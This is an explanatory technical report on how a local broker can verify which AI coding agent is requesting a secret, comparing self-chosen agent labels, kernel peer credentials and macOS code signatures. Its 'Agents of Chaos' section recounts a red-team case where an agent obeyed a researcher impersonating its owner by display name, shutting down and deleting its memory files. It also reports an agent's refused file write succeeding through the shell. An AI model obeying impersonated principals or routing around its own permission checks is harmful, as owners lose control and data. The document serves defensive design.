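# Process identity as evidence for AI agents: agent labels, code signatures and executable paths compared

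## What an access check can know about a running program

Process identity is the set of facts that an operating system keeps about a running program, such as the user account it runs under, the file it came from and the company that signed that file. These facts have a new use with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI read and write files on a developer's machine, run shell commands and start further agents to work in parallel. Such an agent eventually requests restricted information, such as a password or the contents of a private folder, and another program must decide whether to provide it.

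The *broker* is the program that guards the resource and makes that decision. The *principal* is the party that the decision is about and that is responsible for the action. The sender of a request chooses the name in it, so the operating system's records give the broker better evidence. But those records describe processes, files and accounts, and none of these is quite what a user means by "the agent".

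### Processes, programs and accounts

A program is stored as an executable file, which contains instructions the machine can run. When someone starts the program, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and everything that runs) creates a *process*, a running instance of the program with its own memory. Starting the same program twice creates two processes. The kernel gives each process a number, called a process identifier or PID, that is unique among current processes but may be reused after the process exits.

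On Linux and macOS, a new program typically starts in two steps. First, an existing process calls fork, which asks the kernel to duplicate it. The Linux manual page *fork(2)* describes the child as an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions, including that the child has its own PID and records its parent's. Then the child calls exec, which replaces the program it is running with another one. The kernel overwrites the old program's memory but keeps the PID. The manual page *execve(2)* calls the common description of exec as starting a new process "highly misleading" because "there is no new process".

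When a developer types an agent's name into a terminal, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) forks, and the copy then execs the agent's file. The new PID briefly belongs to a process that is still running the shell. A PID therefore identifies a process, but the program running in that process can change.

When a process execs a script, the kernel runs the interpreter named in the script's first line, such as Python or Node, and passes it the script's path as an argument. The resulting process therefore has the interpreter as its program file.

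Each process also carries the numeric ID of a user account. A child gets copies of its parent's user IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, and exec normally leaves them unchanged. The kernel uses the *effective* user ID to decide what a process may do. The exception to inheritance is an executable file with a set-user-ID mark. When a process execs such a file, its effective user ID becomes that of the file's owner.

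### Why permissions do not separate an agent from its user

Processes inherit their user ID, so when a developer's shell starts an agent and the agent starts Python or git, they all run under the developer's ID. The agent can therefore read any file the developer can read. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that file permissions belong to the file and apply to every app and process alike. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent on Linux keeps its keys and tokens in a file with mode 0600, which lets only the owning account read or write it. This keeps out other people who use the machine, but not other programs that the same person runs.

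Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked in today's agents for counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found that 65 mechanisms had no counterpart, and most of those 65 were protections. They write that anything the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the model was following the user's request or a sentence in a downloaded file. The title refers to ring 0, a processor's most privileged level, and the comparison concerns the inside of the agent, where no boundary separates trusted from untrusted text. The kernel still limits the agent to its user's rights, and a sandbox can narrow them further.

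A broker cannot rely on an agent's own permission rules. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, and that a file write refused by the agent's file tool succeeded through the shell. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing* explains the shell result for Claude Code. The built-in file tools run inside the agent's own process, whereas shell commands run in child processes, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. This matters to a broker because a request made during the agent's work may come from a child process with a different PID and a different program file.

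Windows follows the same pattern. Each process carries an access token that records its account and privileges. Netwrix's *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026) describes how an agent and its helper programs inherit the token of whoever launched them. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) introduced an exception, an "agent workspace" in which each agent has an account separate from the user's, so that ordinary file permissions can distinguish between them. Microsoft released it as a preview, off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent that a developer directs still runs in the user's session, with optional tags on its processes and tokens so that administrators can attribute its actions afterwards.

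On a Mac, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) adds a check on each program. It records which programs may use private data and devices. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders among the places an app needs the user's consent to access. In macOS 26.4, when an app tries to read one of those folders, TCC looks for an approval in its database and checks the app's signature, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026).

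### Four things called "the agent"

An administrator's rule that "only the build agent may have the key" could refer to any software from the build agent's publisher, that particular program regardless of who runs it, the single instance running now, or whatever is working for a certain user on a certain task. A second copy of the program, started by a colleague on the same machine, would satisfy only the first two readings.

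Not all of these four (publisher, program, running instance, and the user or task served) can be principals. A publisher can, because it is a company or person that signs its code and can answer for what it shipped. A user can too. The program is a file with identical copies on any number of machines, so it cannot be a principal, but it serves in an access decision as evidence of who published it. A task cannot be a principal either. It can limit what an approval covers, but somebody else has to give the approval and answer for it.

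It is harder to decide whether a running instance can count as a principal. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on measuring the authority that agent systems grant, allows both human and model-based participants to count as instances of a principal if each one's contributions can be attributed to it. That condition suits a local access check, where one running instance can be a principal if a user has approved it and the broker can tell its requests from everyone else's. The principal is then that one approved session, and the approval should end when the session does.

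*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides identity differently, separating the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running workload, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. The workload corresponds to the running instance in this report, and the delegated authority is close to the user or task. The kernel has little information about the other two levels. If the model runs on a remote server, the local machine has no record of it. Someone can also rewrite an agent's instructions without changing the program file, so two processes running the same signed program may behave as quite different agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a cryptographic identity that ties together who built an agent, what code it runs and who authorised its deployment. This covers the publisher, the program and the user, but does not identify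 which of several running copies is making a request.

Current operating systems have no field for the task a program is performing. According to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), their security models assume a user or service with known privileges and a stable intent, whereas agents often need delegated authority with explicit limits and a way to revoke it. A broker that uses the purpose of a request to decide access has to get that information from outside the kernel.

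### How a request reaches the broker

Programs on one machine often communicate through a local socket, a two-way channel that the kernel maintains between two processes. The broker creates the socket, usually under a name in the file system, and the agent connects to it. Permissions on the socket's file can keep other accounts from connecting, but file permissions don't distinguish between programs running under the same account.

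The broker now has two kinds of information. The first is the message, which the client writes. It might contain the agent's name, version, current task and even a PID, but any other program that can connect could send the same message. The second is the *peer credentials*, facts about the process at the other end that the broker gets from the kernel in a separate call.

On Linux the call uses the SO_PEERCRED option, which returns the peer's PID, user ID and group ID (Linux man-pages, *unix(7)*, 2026). On macOS the LOCAL_PEERCRED option returns the peer's effective user ID and its groups. Apple's kernel header *bsd/sys/un.h* defines separate options for the PID and for the audit token, a kernel record that identifies a process by its PID and a version number. The macOS Device Drivers Manual's *UNIX(4)* describes the credentials as reliable because neither side can influence them except by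 connecting or listening under different credentials.

Linux also lets the sender attach credentials to each message. The kernel checks them, so an ordinary process can attach only its own PID and IDs that it holds. A process with administrator-level privileges can attach the PID of any existing process. These credentials therefore protect a broker against the user's ordinary programs, but not against someone who already controls the machine. Nearly all evidence from an operating system has this limit.

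The credentials the broker gets from SO_PEERCRED are those the client had when it connected. An open connection survives exec by default, and a child process inherits copies of its parent's open connections. The latest message may therefore come from a different program or process than the one that opened the connection.

Peer credentials also contain little information, with no program name, file location or signature. But the broker can use the PID or audit token in them to ask the operating system for more. Apple's *es_process_t*, the record that describes a macOS process to security software, holds the executable file, the start time, the parent process and the responsible process (the one macOS holds answerable for another's requests). It also holds three values from the code signature, the cryptographic data that ties a program's contents to the holder of a signing key. These are the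 signing identifier (a name the signer chose), the Team ID (ten characters that Apple assigns to a developer team) and the cdhash (a fingerprint of one exact build).

### A running example

The following case is invented. A broker on a Mac holds a deployment key, which lets its holder publish new versions of a company's software. The broker runs under an account of its own, so the user's programs cannot simply read the key from disk. The user has approved one agent to receive it, and at the time of the approval the broker could see these facts:

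| Fact | Value | Where the broker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent label | build-agent | The text of the request |
| User ID | 501 | The kernel, through the socket |
| PID | 4120 | The kernel, through the socket |
| Executable path | /opt/example/agent | The kernel's record of the process |
| Signing identifier | com.example.agent | The program's code signature |
| Team ID | EXAMPLE123 | The program's code signature |

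Later a request for the key arrives from a client that calls itself "build-agent". The request may come from the process the user approved, the same agent after an update or a restart, a helper the agent started, or a script the user downloaded an hour ago. The broker has to tell these apart using the facts in the table and a few similar ones.

Each fact about a running program can be judged by who can set it, which legitimate changes break the match, and what exactly it identifies. The user ID is hard to forge because an ordinary program cannot switch to an arbitrary account's ID. It stays the same when the agent is updated, moved or restarted. About the only legitimate change that would break the match is giving the agent its own account, as Microsoft's agent workspace does. But the user ID identifies only an account, so a broker that checked nothing else would also give the key to the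 downloaded script, which runs as user 501 too.

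## Names that agents choose for themselves

The name "build-agent" in the running example is an *agent label*, a name or description that the agent, or whoever sends the request, can choose. Labels are convenient to write rules about because they can stay the same through legitimate changes, such as when the agent updates itself, moves to another folder or restarts. But the script that the user downloaded an hour ago can send the same label.

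### Who sets each label

| Label | Who sets it | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Process name | The program's file name at first, then the process itself | Lists of running programs |
| Environment variable | The process that starts the program | Passing settings to a new program |
| User-Agent string | The program that sends a web request | Compatibility and visitor statistics |
| MCP client name | The client's developer | Display, logs and debugging |
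| Agent card | Whoever publishes the agent | Helping other agents find it |
| Chat display name | The holder of the chat account | Showing people who is writing |

Linux takes a process's name from the program's file at exec, but the process can then replace it with any text of up to 15 characters. The name can look like stronger evidence than the others because a broker reads it from the kernel, but the process may have chosen it. Rules that search for a known process name further up the process tree depend on the same text. The signing identifier in a code signature is also a chosen name.

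An environment variable is a piece of named text that a process passes to the programs it starts. Those programs normally pass it on, so a variable that identifies an agent also reaches the agent's helpers and any script they run. Finding the variable in a process shows only that some earlier process set it.

The User-Agent string is a label that a program sends with each web request to identify itself. Nearly every browser's string begins with "Mozilla". Early websites sent better pages to browsers with that name, so the makers of other browsers copied it.

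The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's side is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* shows that in MCP's TypeScript software development kit, the developer types in the client's name as a string when creating the client. Clients used to send this name once, when they connected. The July 2026 version of MCP removed that opening exchange, and clients now send the name with each request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

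According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the protocol does not verify the name a client reports for itself. Software should not rely on this name for security decisions, or even change its behaviour because of it. The client may also leave the name out.

Programs sometimes have legitimate reasons to send a name other than their own. Portel's *Protocol Transparency* describes a proxy that passes requests between a client and its tools and reports its name as "claude-desktop" instead of "ncp-oss". This is meant to keep logs accurate, since the person is using Claude Desktop as the client, but the tool receives whatever name the proxy sends.

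An agent card is a file that describes an agent to other agents, including its name, its skills and where to reach it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced by Google, uses these cards, and publishers can sign them. Otsuka and colleagues found that these signatures provide only integrity, and that A2A leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. Because a copy of the card passes the same check, the signature does not show that the program presenting the card is the agent it describes.

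Services rely on agents' labels more than they should when agents share credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to a service. When two agents use the same key, the service may have only their labels to tell them apart.

### How much a matching label should change the broker's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. It starts from the prior odds, the odds that the approved agent is asking before the broker looks at the evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

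posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | approved agent) / P(evidence | impostor)

The fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the approved agent sent the request, divided by the probability of seeing it if an impostor did.

Suppose nine in ten requests for the deployment key come from the approved agent, so the prior odds are 9:1. The approved agent always sends the label "build-agent". If every impostor sends it too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9:1. A broker that released the key on this evidence would give it to the wrong program one time in ten.

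Suppose the broker uses a harder check, which the approved agent always passes and only 1% of impostors pass. The ratio is 1/0.01, or 100, so the odds become 900:1.

Adding more labels does not help. An impostor that can copy the client name can usually copy the process name and the environment variable too, so each match has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of these ratios is also 1.

A label can catch accidents, because a stray program that is not impersonating anything will probably not send "build-agent". If half of the wrong programs are strays like this, the ratio is 1/0.5 and a match raises the odds to 18:1. That gain disappears once someone writes a program to get past the rule, because the name is easy to learn. For a valuable secret, the broker's designer should therefore estimate the denominator for an impostor who knows what the broker checks.

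A missing label is more informative than a matching one. If the approved agent always sends its name, a request without the name almost certainly comes from something else. The broker can reasonably refuse a request because its label is missing or wrong, but a correct label is not enough reason to grant one.

An impostor that sends many requests might also shift the prior odds from 9:1 to 1:9. The harder check would then raise the odds only to about 11:1, so about one in twelve accepted requests would come from an impostor.

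### Claims that cost the sender something

The ratio also explains why some labels are credible. If a service lets people publish releases but lets agents only read them, a program that declares "I am an agent" loses the right to publish, so an impostor has little reason to make that claim. Common-law courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because those statements went against the speaker's own interest.

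Suppose that half of the service's requests come from agents, that 60% of agents declare themselves, and that one in a thousand requests from other programs carries the declaration by mistake. The ratio for the declaration is 0.6/0.001, or 600, so the service can safely apply the stricter rules when it sees one. A missing declaration is much weaker evidence, because agents would still send more than a quarter of the undeclared requests, and the agents that would benefit most from the extra rights are the most likely to omit the declaration.

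A site can trust a sender's own statement that it is a program only while that label reduces the sender's rights. Some news sites let Google's search crawler read articles that other visitors have to pay for, so those visitors have a reason to call themselves Googlebot, even though the name identifies them as a program. Google publishes the network addresses its crawlers use so that sites can check the claim against the sender's address, which the sender cannot simply type in as it can a name.

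### A web address that vouches for a name

A name is better evidence when somebody other than the sender vouches for it. MCP has a procedure for this when an agent uses an online service through a person's account. The procedure builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An *authorization server* asks the user for consent, on a page that has to name the program, and then issues a token that the program presents with its requests.

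In dynamic client registration, the client supplies its own name. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, objected that this made servers trust what clients asserted about themselves. They proposed using a web address as the client's identifier instead. MCP adopted the proposal, and its July 2026 version deprecates dynamic client registration.

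Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* gives the current procedure:

1. The client's developer publishes a *metadata document* at a secure web address. It contains that address, the client's name, and the redirect addresses to which the authorization server may send the user's browser after consent.
2. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, giving the document's address as its identifier and one of the redirect addresses.
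3. The server logs the user in and downloads the document. It checks that the identifier inside matches the document's address exactly and that the redirect address is on the list. It may also restrict which domains it accepts.
4. The server shows the user a consent page with the name from the document.
5. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser to the redirect address with a temporary code. The client collects the code there and exchanges it for a token.

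Only someone who controls the website can publish the document, so the website's owner vouches for the name and redirect addresses. Parecki (2025) writes, "If you trust example.com, you trust the client."

A client identifier is substantial evidence when the client runs on a web server, because the redirect address is on the developer's own site. If an impostor uses the identifier, the authorization code still goes to the real client. The developer can also publish a public key in the client's metadata document and have the client prove that it holds the matching private key.

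### An impostor on the user's own machine

Desktop agents lack both protections. Their redirect address usually begins with "localhost", a name that every computer uses for itself. The developer can list a localhost address on its website but cannot control which program on the user's machine receives the data sent there. The metadata document is also public, so another program can present the document's address as its own identifier.

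Carleton and Parecki call this risk localhost URL impersonation. They say it is hard to detect because the server gets the correct document and the user sees the correct client name. They treat a full solution as out of scope for their proposal and note that dynamic registration carries the same risk.

The July 2026 specification keeps this limit. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that metadata documents "cannot prevent localhost URL impersonation by themselves". Authorization servers must show the user the host name of the redirect address, should add warnings when a client has only localhost addresses, and may require further attestation.

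The user can tell from the host name and the warning that the code will go to a program on their own machine, which is useful if they believed they were connecting a website. But the genuine desktop agent produces the same host name and warning, so the likelihood ratio between it and a local impostor is still 1.

MCP also requires a safeguard called PKCE, in which the client creates a secret at the start of the exchange and must present it to redeem the authorization code. This protects a genuine client if another program intercepts its code. It doesn't help when an impostor starts the exchange, because the impostor then creates the secret.

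Parecki and Smith (2025) suggest in *Client ID Metadata Document* that servers extend trust gradually. When a server first receives an identifier, it would show only the domain name, on a bright red consent screen. It would drop the large warning after about ten users had authorised the client, show the client's name after about a hundred, and add its logo after about a thousand. This makes it harder for an unknown developer to gain trust with an impressive name. However, it may worsen local impersonation, since an impostor that presents a popular agent's address also benefits from that agent's reputation.

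### Attestation of native apps

Carleton and Parecki answer local impersonation with *platform attestation*, in which the maker of the device or its operating system vouches for the app. Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity are examples. In their design, the app sends the platform's signed statement to the developer's server, which checks it and returns a signed credential for the app to present to the authorization server. An impostor that copies the app's public identifier would still need this credential.

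Parecki and Smith judge that app attestation makes impersonating iOS and Android apps "unreasonably expensive". In their November 2025 slides, they report nothing close to a standard pattern for desktop clients. They tentatively suggest that companies could install a credential through their device-management software, or that desktop operating systems could adopt the kind of app attestation that phones have. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which mostly run on desktop machines.

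Carleton and Parecki also consider a version that needs no help from the platform, in which the developer's server issues short-lived credentials after some other check, such as the client's normal login. This makes an attack harder, but an impostor could still relay its requests through the developer's server and get a valid credential.

*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines an attestation that a particular running copy of a client presents to a server. The attestation is tied to a cryptographic key, so someone who copies only the attestation cannot use it. The October 2026 text is still a draft, as is *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which MCP's procedure depends on.

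Attestation helps remote servers identify the program at the other end of a connection, because they cannot query the kernel of the user's machine. The broker in the running example can query that kernel, so it does not depend on a future desktop attestation standard.

### A display name that changed the outcome

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) recorded what can happen when an agent itself trusts a label. They ran agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, stored memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

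One of the agents, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to the owner. The second researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris".

The name change failed in the same channel. Discord gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID didn't match the name and refused again.

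The same display name worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash treated the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It followed instructions to shut down and to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access to it.

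The case proves the failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They also say their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

Here an agent misjudged a person, whereas the broker has to judge an agent, but the lesson still applies because the mistake was in the comparison. The account's user ID was the same in both channels, but Ash had an earlier record to compare it with only in the first. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that it is available in every channel. A broker likewise needs to store what it learned about the approved process and compare each new request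 with that record, even when the request arrives over a new connection.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from July 2026, likewise prohibits servers from using earlier requests to establish who a client is, even when those requests came over the same connection.

Software without a language model can also make Ash's mistake. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that some of OpenClaw's chat connections turned a list of approved display names into permanent account IDs when the service started. If somebody else was using an approved name then, the software could record that person's ID as trusted. The remedy is to list the permanent ID when the user grants approval.

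The same thing could happen to the broker. Suppose it has no record of the build agent yet, and it stores the Team ID and path of the first program that calls itself "build-agent". Its later checks may be strict, but they will compare requests with whichever program used the name first. The user has to approve the Team ID and path, or choose the program in a way that does not depend on its label.

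### What labels are good for

Labels are useful where a false one would do little harm. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, and since October 2025 it has had optional fields for each side's name and version. Agent Client Protocol (2025) lists three uses for them: showing users which agent is running, measuring how popular each agent and client is, and tracing faults to a particular version.

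A name on an approval prompt influences a security decision, so the broker needs to display it with some care. If the prompt reads "build-agent wants the deployment key", the user has only the name to judge the request by. The broker can instead start with facts it has checked, such as the publisher and the program's location, and present the name as the requester's own description.

The broker should log the label next to the evidence from the operating system. The label helps a person find the right entries, and a mismatch between the label and the evidence deserves attention. If the label "build-agent" suddenly comes from a program with a different Team ID, the cause may be a harmless proxy, a change of publisher or an impostor.

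Cooperating programs can also use labels to route work, for example by sending every message marked "build-agent" to the same queue. This is safe if reaching the queue gives the sender no extra rights. Routing by the name of the requested action is safer still. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement, MCP requests sent over the web now name the requested tool in a header, so a gateway can route them without reading the whole message. If the server checks that the header matches the request inside, a client gains nothing by naming the wrong tool, because it gets only the tool it named.

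## Code signatures: who published the program

In the running example, the broker gets the signing identifier com.example.agent and the Team ID EXAMPLE123 from the build agent's code signature. An impostor can copy the identifier as easily as an agent label. But to pass a proper check of the Team ID, it needs a signing key that Apple has certified for that developer team, or a way to run its own code inside a program that the team signed.

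### How a developer signs a program

Signing depends on hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing a single byte of the data gives a different value. Apple's *TN3126*, a technical note on hashes in code signing, shows the process on a small demonstration app:

1. The signing tool divides the executable into pages, here of 4,096 bytes each, and hashes every page. The demonstration app has 14 page hashes.
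2. The tool also hashes parts that are not machine code. These include the app's settings file, its images and other resources, and its *entitlements*, the special abilities that a program claims in its signature.
3. It collects all these hashes in a table called the *code directory*.
4. It hashes the code directory. The result is the code directory hash, or *cdhash*.
5. It signs the code directory with the developer's private key and attaches the certificates that others need to check the signature.

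The code directory also contains the signing identifier, the Team ID and some option flags, according to Mothers Ruin's *All About Code Signing*, a guide by a Mac software developer. The whole structure comes down to two formulas:

hash of page i = SHA-256(page i)

cdhash = first 20 bytes of SHA-256(all page hashes, other hashes, signing identifier, Team ID, flags)

If someone changes one byte on page 5, the page's hash no longer matches the one in the code directory. Correcting the code directory would change its cdhash. The developer's signature covers only the original code directory, so whoever made the change would have to sign the program again with their own key.

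A program built for both Intel and Apple processors contains two sets of machine code. Each set has its own code directory, so one release can have two cdhashes.

### The certificate chain

Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a program with the private one. Others can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the program, but the key does not identify that person. A certificate links the key to a name, because its issuer signs a statement that the public key belongs to a certain developer.

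Apple's *TN3161* describes a chain of three certificates for a typical Mac app. Apple's developer website issues the *leaf* certificate to the developer. An intermediate authority, such as Apple's Developer ID Certification Authority, signs the leaf. Apple's root authority signs the intermediate certificate, and Apple's operating systems trust the root certificate by default. To check the signature, a program follows the chain from the leaf to the root.

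Apple puts the developer's Team ID in the organizational unit (OU) field of the leaf certificate. The field holds ordinary text, and anyone who makes their own certificate can write EXAMPLE123 in it. The Team ID is good evidence only when the certificate chain leads to Apple, because Apple fills in that field on the certificates it issues. If a broker reads the Team ID without checking the chain, the ID is no better evidence than an agent label.

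### What the signer chooses and what Apple assigns

The signer chooses the signing identifier. It often looks like a reversed web address, but the signer does not have to own the corresponding domain. For command-line tools, developers often use the file name.

In January 2026, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, warned developers in *Code Signing Identifiers Explained* not to assume that an identifier beginning with "com.apple." means the code is Apple's. Quinn adds that malicious code may have an identifier made of arbitrary bytes that are not text. A broker that displays the identifier in an approval prompt should therefore treat it as untrusted input.

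Two programs can also share an identifier by accident. In the forum thread *trusting the team_id codesign naming scheme?*, a developer listed the programs that had recently run on a machine and found two with the identifier "chrome_crashpad_handler". The one that Google Chrome started had Google's Team ID, and the one that Microsoft Teams started had Microsoft's.

Apple assigns the Team ID. Quinn, in *trusting the team_id codesign naming scheme?*, says that Apple will never issue the same Team ID to another team, and that only a team's authorised members can ship code signed with its ID. A footnote makes an exception for security breaches. These assurances cover Mac programs with a Developer ID signature, which Apple provides for software distributed outside its App Store.

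A signature check that reads only the identifier is no better evidence than an agent label, because an impostor can copy either one. An impostor who has an Apple certificate and knows that the check expects com.example.agent can sign its own program with that identifier, and the signature will be valid.

Checking only the Team ID is too broad for releasing the deployment key, because the Team ID covers everything the publisher signs. If the build agent's publisher also makes a chat program, a rule that checked only for EXAMPLE123 would also give the chat program the key. The broker needs to check both the Team ID, to establish the publisher, and the identifier, to select one of that publisher's programs.

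### Checking the process and not just its file

The file at /opt/example/agent can change while the agent is running, for instance when an updater replaces it. If the broker then checks the file, it inspects the new version, although the old version sent the request.

Apple's *Code Signing Services* separates *code objects*, which represent running code, from *static code objects*, which represent files. According to comments in Apple's source code, checking a file is secure only if nobody modifies the code during the check, and the result holds only while the code remains unmodified. Starting from a running process and looking up its file does not solve this problem, since *SecCode.h*, an older Apple source file, describes the link between them as "generally reliable" but "NOT guaranteed to be secure".

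macOS has a separate function for checking a running process, *SecCodeCheckValidity(_:_:_:)*. According to Apple, it gets the current validity of the code from the code's *host*, which is the kernel for an ordinary process, and then tests the code against any rule the caller supplies. Apple says this check is secure against attempts to modify the file the code came from.

The kernel can check a program while it runs because the signature has a separate hash for each page. When the kernel loads a page into memory, it can compare the page with its hash without reading the whole program first. Apple notes that macOS does not always make this check, but a developer can turn it on by default for a program by enabling the *hardened runtime*, a set of restrictions on what can happen inside a process.

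The broker in the running example could therefore check a request as follows:

1. It gets the audit token of the process at the other end of the connection from the kernel.
2. It asks macOS for the code object that corresponds to the token.
3. It tests this code object against the rule it stored when the user approved the agent.
4. If the test succeeds, it reads the identifier and Team ID for its prompt and log.

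The caller has to validate the code before reading its signing information. Apple warns that the function for reading this information may return partial data when a signature is corrupt or invalid.

Programs that communicate through XPC, Apple's messaging system for local processes, can leave most of this work to macOS. An Apple technical note quoted in *Inside Code Signing Technotes* (2022) recommends that a service set a signing requirement on the connection. macOS 14.4 added another way to write such requirements, *LightweightCodeRequirements*, which has separate types for files, running processes and programs about to start. This separation should make it harder for a developer to apply the wrong kind of check.

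### A designated requirement for the build agent

Apple calls a rule about signed code a *requirement*. The most useful one for the broker is the *designated requirement*, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the verifier has seen before.

Assume that the build agent's publisher distributes it directly, with a Developer ID signature. Its designated requirement then consists of five clauses joined by "and":

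| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `identifier "com.example.agent"` | The signing identifier of this particular program |
| `anchor apple generic` | A certificate chain that leads to Apple's root |
| `certificate 1[field.1.2.840.113635.100.6.2.6]` | An intermediate certificate that Apple has marked for Developer ID |
| `certificate leaf[field.1.2.840.113635.100.6.1.13]` | A developer certificate that Apple has marked for Developer ID applications |
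| `certificate leaf[subject.OU] = EXAMPLE123` | The publisher's Team ID |

The leaf is the developer's certificate, and certificate 1 was used to sign it. The long numbers identify fields that Apple adds to certificates, and a clause containing one requires only that the field exists. App Catalog's *Claude* lists a requirement with the same five parts for Anthropic's desktop app, where the identifier is com.anthropic.claudefordesktop and the Team ID is Q6L2SF6YDW.

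Without the Apple anchor, anyone could make a certificate with EXAMPLE123 in the right field. The two Developer ID clauses keep out test builds. Apple also issues development certificates to individual team members, and these contain the same Team ID. Without the Developer ID clauses, a program that one employee signed on a laptop could pass as the released agent.

Apple's tools often write a longer requirement with an alternative for the Mac App Store. The App Store re-signs each app with Apple's own certificate, so the developer's Team ID is no longer in the leaf certificate. In the example that Mothers Ruin annotates, a program needs the right identifier and either an App Store certificate or a Developer ID certificate with the right Team ID. A broker needs both alternatives if users can get the agent both through the App Store and outside it.

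### Which changes break the match

None of the five clauses refers to the file's name, folder or version. The signature is inside the executable, so it moves with the file. The cdhash does not depend on the name or folder either, but it identifies one exact build.

| Change to the build agent | Designated requirement | cdhash |
|---|---|---|
| The user renames the file | Still matches | Still matches |
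| The user moves the file to another folder | Still matches | Still matches |
| The publisher releases an update | Still matches | No longer matches |
| The publisher gets a new Developer ID certificate and signs an update with it | Still matches | No longer matches |
| The publisher changes the signing identifier | No longer matches | No longer matches |
| Someone else modifies the program and signs it again | No longer matches | No longer matches |

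The first two rows apply to a standalone program or a complete app. An app's signature also lists the files inside it by path, so renaming one breaks the signature.

Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* (2016) uses Apple Mail to explain why an update counts as the same program. If Mail's designated requirement is that Apple signed the program and that the identifier is com.apple.Mail, a later version still counts as Mail even if every byte of the executable has changed. Nobody else can make a program that counts as Mail, because only Apple can sign as Apple.

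macOS applies this to passwords in the keychain, its store for secrets. When an app saves a password, macOS stores the app's designated requirement along with it. Later versions of the app can read the password if they satisfy that stored requirement. The broker can do the same for the deployment key by recording the requirement at approval and testing each later request against its own record.

The broker should not test a program only against the requirement in the program's own signature. Apple's command-line signing tool reports whether a program "satisfies its Designated Requirement", but an impostor's program can satisfy the impostor's own requirement. The signer can also replace the default requirement. At approval, the broker should therefore verify the program's Team ID and identifier and build the requirement from them, rather than adopt the one in the signature.

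Old versions of a program also satisfy its designated requirement. If an early release of the build agent had a flaw that let other programs control it, someone could run that release and exploit the flaw. A broker can prevent this by accepting only certain cdhashes, but then somebody has to approve every update.

### Ad hoc signatures and lost permissions

Some signed programs contain no publisher's name. An *ad hoc* signature contains the hashes but no certificate, so it shows whether the program has changed since signing, but not who signed it. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025) calls this a weak form of identification and notes that almost all the value of code signing comes from being able to trace a signature to a certificate authority.

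In the Apple forum thread *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?*, Quinn explains that macOS generally tracks programs by their designated requirement. Ad hoc signed code has no stable designated requirement, so macOS cannot match the updated app to the old version, and the app loses its permission. Quinn recommends a signing identity issued by Apple, but considers ad hoc signing suitable for open-source tools such as those in the Homebrew package manager.

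In Apple's *drmaker.cpp*, source code from 2012, the function that builds a default designated requirement combines the program's identifier with clauses about its certificates. If there are no certificates, as with ad hoc signed code, the function produces nothing. According to a comment in the code, a requirement for ad hoc code would need the code directory, which does not exist yet at that point. The code directory has to contain a hash of the requirement, so the requirement cannot contain a hash of the finished code directory. macOS therefore has to work out the requirement for such a program afterwards, from the hash of its code directory (the cdhash).

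Liu's *TCC pins your Accessibility grant to a cdhash. Every rebuild breaks it* describes the effect on ClaudeDeck, which lets a developer switch between Claude Code sessions with a small programmable keypad. A background program needed the Accessibility permission, which allows one program to control others. The permission Liu granted worked until the next run of the installer, which rebuilt the program. System Settings still showed the permission as switched on, but macOS refused the program's requests. Removing the entry and adding it again helped only until the next installation.

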